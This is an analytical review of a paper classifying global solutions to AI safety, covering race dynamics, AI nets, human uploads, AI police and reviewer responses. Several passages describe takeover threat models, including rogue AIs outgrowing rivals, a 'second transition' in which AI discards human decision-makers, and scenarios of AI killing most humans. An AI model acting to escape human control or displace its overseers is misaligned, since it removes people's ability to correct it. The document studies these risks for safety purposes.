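Turchin and colleagues report that fewer teams mean less risk, and that it is better if teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. They are right about information but leave out an exception to the finding about numbers. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams make the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues explain that in this situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Turchin and colleagues also state that ignorance would slow down the race, but the model does not measure speed. It shows that ignorance makes the teams more careful.

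The exception probably doesn't help the case for a net. AI companies may hide their best systems, but they publish test results and outsiders rank their models, so the real situation is closest to the one in which all teams know each other's capabilities. In that situation, extra teams always increase the danger.

A net of AIs therefore needs many projects, which also make the race to build AI more dangerous. Turchin and colleagues write that more projects make it more likely both that several AIs take off together and that some projects have very little safety, but they do not say which effect is larger. The model cannot show this either, because it assumes that the first AI decides the outcome, which is what a net would prevent.

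In the model, less enmity between teams could ease the conflict. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*), so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as safe as two with an enmity of 1. Many teams may be tolerable if each would be nearly as content with a rival's success as with its own. Bostrom similarly argues that commitments to share the benefits of AI would give developers less reason to put speed before safety.

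### How many AIs there are likely to be

According to Turchin and colleagues, the number of superintelligent AIs depends mainly on the speed of takeoff and the number of teams. The slower the takeoff, the more teams can catch up before one dominates. In 2019 they put the number of teams "within an order of magnitude of 100" and attributed most research to around ten major companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI. They thought there were already enough teams for several fast takeoffs to happen at once. As a precedent, they noted that inventors filed the first two telephone patent applications within three hours of each other in 1876.

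In late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with others not far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

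The gap is wider for hacking and related dangerous skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Open weights also fall well short of an open net. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

A three-month gap between developers is small if takeoff lasts years, because several of them will be at a similar stage throughout. If takeoff lasts weeks, the leader could finish before the next developer starts.

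The most detailed evidence on speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

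The 2019 paper mentions an argument by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that self-improvement may slow down, which would let other AIs catch up. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has so far observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

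Such acceleration could prevent a net from forming. If progress is twice as fast, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. But so far the best open-weight developers have kept up. Raschka found a lag at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. The leaders' unreleased models may be further ahead.

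They also have reasons to stay out of an open net. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that releasing it could speed up other developers.

### Humans as part of AI

A net of AIs that works like an immune system might not protect people, because they might not be part of it. The fourth group of solutions would make humans part of the AI. In the most direct version, developers build an AI around a human core, which could be an upload or a person with neural implants and software tools. Turchin and colleagues argue that this removes the alignment problem, because there is only one agent, whose values develop over time. But the problem returns if that person's values conflict with everyone else's.

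Other versions involve many people. Brain interfaces might link augmented humans into a network, or a swarm of uploads might work together as a superintelligence. Parents might use genetic modification to have more intelligent children. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green note that most of these technologies lag behind AI and that uploading may never be possible.

Two of the ways Turchin, Denkenberger and Green describe for humans to become part of AI need no change to the human body. In a self-improving organisation, the employees, owners, computers and procedures improve together, and the organisation as a whole becomes superintelligent. A nation-state could similarly become an AI-state and keep most of its laws, territory and people. They think this is most likely in a slow takeoff that lasts years, and expect AI-states to merge with self-improving organisations, perhaps by acquiring them.

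The taxonomy also includes cases in which a hostile AI keeps some humans as slaves, either to bargain with or to use their brains for computing. People would be part of the system only in that it used them, and the outcome would reach no higher than the two lowest levels of the taxonomy's safety scale.

All these arrangements could end in what Turchin and colleagues, following Bostrom, call the "second transition", in which a more powerful AI appears inside a system of people and machines and no longer needs the people. Competition encourages this because, once human judgement is the slowest part of an organisation, a rival that removes it has an advantage, just as a trading firm gains by letting its algorithms act without approval. They conclude that any such system would need AI police to prevent a second transition. But the police would have to keep up with AIs that think faster than people,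 and would be under the same pressure to leave people out.

Anthropic, where people and AI improve the next AI together, resembles a self-improving organisation. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in pace, as METR tentatively estimates, the company would work at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. This estimate covers how much the people gain from the AI, but not how much the AI would lose without the people, which is what a second transition depends on.

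### Does the number of AIs sort the solutions?

Turchin and colleagues claim that all global solutions depend on one main variable, "how many different AI systems will be eventually created". Three of their examples are hard to place by that rule.

The AI-medium is the hardest. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green model it on evolution, markets and science, in which millions of agents pursue their own goals and their interaction solves problems that none could solve alone. The medium has no goals of its own. It improves faster than any of its parts because the improvement comes from how they exchange information. It would not need to conquer the world, since it would appear everywhere at once.

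This does not make it safe. One agent might outgrow the medium and destroy it. The writer Scott Alexander describes another possibility, in which competing market agents sacrifice all human values to economic growth.

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green classify the AI-medium under "One AI", but it is also the largest size of net, with uncountably many members. The number of members can't settle where the AI-medium belongs, because a market has millions of participants and is still one market. Turchin and his coauthors instead distinguish a net from a medium by how its members coordinate their goals, which they do more closely in a net.

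AI police appear under "One AI" as a form of AI Nanny, under "Many AI" as something the members of a net set up, and in the fourth group as a defence against the second transition. Several kinds of world would need policing, but the important difference is who commands the police, which might be a world government or the AIs themselves.

The fourth group, "Humans as part of AI", describes what the systems consist of, while the other three describe how many there are, so the groups overlap. A single human upload that guards the world is one AI, and Turchin, Denkenberger and Green list it as a form of AI Nanny, but they also list it in the fourth group because it is human. The fourth group also includes several AI-states and a swarm of uploads, and both states and uploads appear again among the sizes of a net.

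Counting independent decision-makers instead of AI systems would solve part of the problem. Thousands of police programs under one government would count as one decision-maker, and a lone upload would count as one human decision-maker. The AI-medium still would not fit, because nobody in it makes decisions for the whole system.

The number of AIs is most useful for predicting how a solution might fail. A world without AI is vulnerable to anyone who secretly builds one. A world with one AI depends on that system's goals and on whoever directs it, and a world with many could end in war or fall to a rogue AI that outgrows the rest. But the number doesn't show who controls the AIs, how far they cooperate or whether people have any say, so a dozen AIs under elected governments would fall into the same group as a dozen that answer to nobody.

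## The approaches the authors recommend, and how the paper was received

The researchers who find the best way to make AI safe will probably not be the ones who build the first powerful system, unless both groups belong to one international project. Turchin and colleagues therefore judge a local solution partly by how it would spread, and they used their taxonomy to look for pairs of one local and one global solution that are less risky together.

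By the end of the paper they have ruled out most of the candidates. They reject preventing AI. They do not expect a self-improving AI that people can control for the next couple of decades, because safety theory lags behind AI itself. The world lacks the coordination to create an AI Nanny and the technology to upload a human mind. They find it most plausible that several companies will accelerate gradually and produce "a mild form of superintelligence". For that situation they recommend five local approaches:

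| Approach | What people would build | Step from local to global |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI Services | Many narrow tools instead of one agent | The tools provide surveillance and AI police |
| Human uploads or mind models | Many human-like AIs of limited ability | These AIs serve as AI police |
| Self-improving organisations | Teams in which people and AI work together | The authors name none |
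| Robotic mind-bricks | Pre-trained AIs with limited ability and built-in safety measures | Wide sales, which give AI police a basis |
| AI safety as a service | Safety methods fitted to each customer's AI | Sales to other developers, as with antivirus software |

### How the five approaches would work

Comprehensive AI Services is Eric Drexler's picture of superintelligence as a large collection of specialised tools. Each may far exceed human ability at its task, but none pursues its own goals. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green see a primitive example in Google, which combines web search, email and file storage in one system that is not an agent. Some of the tools could monitor for rogue AIs elsewhere.

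The second approach relies on minds that resemble human ones, either uploads or simplified models of the brain. Its appeal is that there would be many of them, none far above human level. But they wouldn't stay near that level automatically. The authors' "AI king" is also an upload, and it would gain most of its power from very fast hardware. Somebody would have to control how fast each mind runs and how many copies its owner makes.

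Self-improving organisations are the odd case, because this approach fails the test that Turchin, Denkenberger and Green set for other people's local solutions. It might keep one organisation's AI under control, but it would do nothing about a careless rival. The authors say that the approach is largely part of Drexler's proposal, and that it could also use Christiano's "iterated amplification", in which people and AI assistants split hard problems into easier ones and developers train the next AI on the results.

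A mind-brick, or "robotic brain", is a safe AI that can do almost any task a customer needs. Its makers would sell it very cheaply, as hardware or through the cloud, so that few people had an economic reason to build anything else. The authors compare it with a proposal in nanotechnology to build small factories that cannot copy themselves instead of robots that can. The difficulty is that the brick must do "almost any task" with "limited ability", so customers who want more than it can do, probably including armed forces and research laboratories, will still pay for a stronger system. Several companies now sell general-purpose models cheaply through the cloud, and competitors have kept building their own.

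The last approach is to sell safety as a product. Turchin and colleagues expect that a company offering support and methods adapted to each customer would reach more developers than researchers who only publish a PDF. The comparison with antivirus software offers limited encouragement, because antivirus software protects its buyer, whereas an AI safety service mostly protects other people from the buyer's AI. Customers tend to underpay for benefits that go to strangers, and a developer with malicious aims would buy only the part that makes the AI obedient.

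The authors do not give all five approaches the same weight. They single out human-AI teams and Drexler's AI services in the abstract, and mention Drexler's services again in the conclusion, along with mind-bricks and safety as a service.

### The return of the AI police

Three of the five approaches depend on AI police to protect the world. Yet Turchin, Denkenberger and Green class AI police as a form of AI Nanny, which they think the world lacks the coordination to create.

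Perhaps they think commerce could succeed where diplomacy fails, because if most offices and factories ran on the same mind-bricks, the seller could notice many dangerous projects without any treaty. But somebody must still decide which projects are dangerous and shut down those whose owners never bought mind-bricks. A company with that authority would have powers that normally belong to states. If one government had that authority, its rivals would have much the same reason to attack as in the "One AI" scenarios.

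The authors' first recommendation would lead to "ubiquitous surveillance", which is a problem even if nobody abuses it. The recommendation conflicts with a warning they repeat in a list of ways to make the AI race safer. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, advises against suggesting draconian surveillance because such suggestions "inadvertently frame efforts to promote beneficial AI as being the problem".

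Turchin, Denkenberger and Green write in their conclusion that they estimated the safety of existing global solutions. Their estimates are verbal, such as "intrinsically risky" for a first AI that takes over the world and "rather safe" for a Nanny made of opaque networks. They give no probabilities or scores, do not compare the five approaches by common criteria, and do not say which of their five levels of outcome each approach would reach. Their only stated rule is that humanity must choose the solution with "the highest probability of successful implementation". That probability does not measure safety, since safety as a service may be far easier to introduce than a worldwide police system and still stop fewer dangerous AIs.

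### Tools that turn into agents

The main objection to Drexler's AI services comes from the writer Gwern Branwen. He argues that an agent is more efficient than a tool because it acts directly, without waiting for a person to use its output, so there is constant pressure to turn tools into agents. Turchin and colleagues accept this objection and concede that AI services could become dangerous agents or create them. They still put services at the top of their list and offer no way to resist the pressure.

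Developers have since behaved much as Gwern expected. By late 2026 they were selling general models that work as agents, alone or in teams, and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These general agents now use older services, such as search engines, email and file storage, as tools on a customer's behalf.

This supports the first half of the objection, about efficiency, better than the second half, about danger. An agent that does one finite job for a customer and then stops is still close to a service, and Drexler's idea could survive as strict limits on what each agent may do and for how long. But those limits would make the agents slower or less convenient, and customers could go to a supplier that didn't impose them. Developers would then need a shared rule to keep the limits in place, so the service model itself needs a transfer mechanism before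 it can provide one for the world.

### Two judgements about the field

Turchin and colleagues called Google the leader among self-improving organisations "by a large margin". Later events cannot show that this was wrong in 2019, but the margin has since gone, and Anthropic, now one of Google's two main rivals, did not exist when the paper came out.

The authors hoped that a leading AI developer with years to spare would use that time for safety work. In an earlier draft, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that Google seemed to have the necessary advantage and could be one to two years ahead. The published paper omits that estimate but still expresses the hope. A plan that relies on a cautious leader has to work whichever company is ahead, because another may take the lead before dangerous systems arrive.

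The authors also judged that a controllable, self-improving AI would probably not be possible as a global solution in the next couple of decades. That period runs to about 2039, so it is too early to say whether they were right, but the forecast already looks weaker on self-improvement than on control. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI already contributes heavily to the development of its successors. People still direct that research, so this is only partial self-improvement, but it arrived in less than eight years. Control has lagged, as the authors feared. Scholefield and colleagues found no test that could certify a system as safe.

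Self-improvement without control is worse than having neither, and it also changes the value of the five recommendations. Research on uploading may take decades and could easily come too late, whereas a company can sell safety methods as soon as they work.

### From the draft to the published paper

The recommendations were a late addition. An earlier draft, which is undated but cites a web page consulted in March 2018, already contains the four groups and most of the catalogue. It has no section on choosing local solutions and mentions neither Comprehensive AI Services nor Gwern's objection. Green was not yet an author, and Turchin and Denkenberger wanted to classify every known global solution in the hope of finding new ones.

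They ended the draft with two problems instead of five recommendations. The first was how to make a rogue AI less likely to appear inside a self-improving organisation, and the second was how to avoid a cold or hot war as countries built AI into their defence systems. The published conclusion omits both, even though the first is the most obvious danger of the third recommendation.

Other claims are more cautious in the paper than in the draft. The draft says that a local solution that cannot spread "will not affect" the course of history, while the paper says that it "cannot in itself determine" that course, which leaves room for safety work that helps but is not sufficient on its own. The draft also says that the opportunity for an international Nanny project appears to be lost, while the paper says only that it may be.

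A paper with the draft's title won a prize in 2018 in a contest held by the Czech company GoodAI, which sought ways to keep an AI race from sacrificing safety or benefiting only a few people. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* reports 59 submissions and a panel of five judges, who read the shortlisted entries without seeing the authors' names. One judge was Yampolskiy, co-author of the survey on which the taxonomy builds. GoodAI's *Round results* lists Turchin and Denkenberger's entry among the top solutions, each of which won $3,000.

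The judges scored every entry from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria: potential impact, feasibility, acceptance by the people involved, ethical integrity and novelty. Turchin and colleagues could have applied the first four to their own recommendations. Uploads would presumably have scored badly on feasibility, and AI police on acceptance. The prize is modest evidence for the taxonomy's merits, because a broad catalogue was well suited to the purpose of this stage. GoodAI's chief executive, Rosa (2018), explained in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that the stage was meant to collect as diverse a pool of ideas as possible, and that testing their robustness would come later.

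### What the reviewers said

Turchin and colleagues submitted the paper on 16 December 2018 for a special issue on coordination and strategy for artificial superintelligence. The journal published the three anonymous reviewers' reports and the authors' replies.

The second reviewer found the text "somewhat chaotic and messy" and hard to classify as an academic paper. Because it mainly surveyed other people's work, the reviewer asked for an original perspective or a more critical discussion of some of the solutions. The authors responded by expanding the introduction and adding a final section. Drexler published his report on AI services in January 2019, while the paper was under review, so the first approach on their list was probably among the additions. They submitted the revision on 2 February, less than seven weeks after the original submission, which may explain why each recommendation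 is only a few lines long.

The third reviewer recommended publication but doubted that the paper offered a classification, because its four groups did not "take much thinking about". The reviewer wanted stronger conclusions and asked what would determine which outcome people end up with. The authors replied that they had shifted the focus to finding the best relation between local and global solutions. This made the paper more useful, since a developer can act on advice about local methods, but it did not answer the reviewer's question. In the published text, the authors say that the final choice depends on the speed of AI progress, which is unknown, but they do not work out which approach would suit a fast takeoff and which a slow one.

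The same reviewer objected to the assumption that politics and capitalism would continue largely unchanged despite such a powerful technology. The authors stated the assumption in the revised version but did not defend it.

The first reviewer asked for definitions and an explicit thesis, and the authors added both. The reviewer also asked how people, in all their diversity, could become part of a much simpler AI. The authors replied that they now described this as participation in human-AI teams. Such teams appear as a recommended solution in the published abstract but not in the draft abstract.

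The first reviewer also asked what good it would do to send messages to a future AI, which would judge any request by its own standards. The authors replied that they had removed the idea, but the abstract still mentions it and the paper still describes a related proposal by Rolf Nelson. Under Nelson's proposal, people would commit now to having a future friendly AI simulate the most likely rogue AIs and switch off any that treated humans badly. A real rogue AI could not be sure it was outside such a simulation, and since it would usually gain little by killing humans, it would prefer to behave well. The authors call this a last line of defence and think it would probably work only on a singleton.

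In the second round, the one reviewer who commented again found the article sufficiently improved, and the journal accepted it on 15 February.

### Later reception

There is little sign that later researchers engaged with the taxonomy in any depth, though the reviewers of 2019 examined its argument more closely. In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), Maas surveyed several hundred works on how to govern powerful AI. Under older collections of proposals, Maas lists the paper's two forerunners, Dewey, and Sotala and Yampolskiy, but not the paper itself. This is weak evidence of neglect, because Maas gives these only as examples and estimates that the review captures at best about 70 per cent of the relevant research. But even inclusion would have been only a passing citation, because Maas mostly lists works by topic without discussing them.

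Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do not mention the paper in their short list of related work. They classify events in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans, rather than solutions. They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If so, they ask whether a state, another institution, an individual or an AI intended it. An event that fits several of the resulting five categories goes into the first one it fits. Turchin and colleagues have no such rule for the overlaps between their groups.

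Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios show how much AI police could miss. The police look for rogue AIs, but the unintentional scenario doesn't involve any. Robots become common as assistants, gain legal rights and take over nearly all work. People lose their influence as consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the scenario about institutions, robotics companies become self-sufficient and fight their own governments until one company releases a pathogen. Those companies resemble the self-improving organisations that Turchin and colleagues recommend.

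Automatic enforcement could itself cause a disaster. In the scenario about states, governments program "red lines" into their drone fleets, and each automatic response crosses another line and triggers a larger response. Rival states that ran separate AI police could face a similar danger.

Critch and Tsimerman propose no solutions. They point out that preventing such a disaster requires the power to prevent it to exist somewhere, "whether centralized or decentralized", and they treat the choice of where as a political question outside the scope of their article. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green cannot leave that question out, because their recommendations would put that power in different places. Safety as a service leaves it with individual developers, including the reckless ones. AI police would take it away from them, and the three authors do not say who should receive it.
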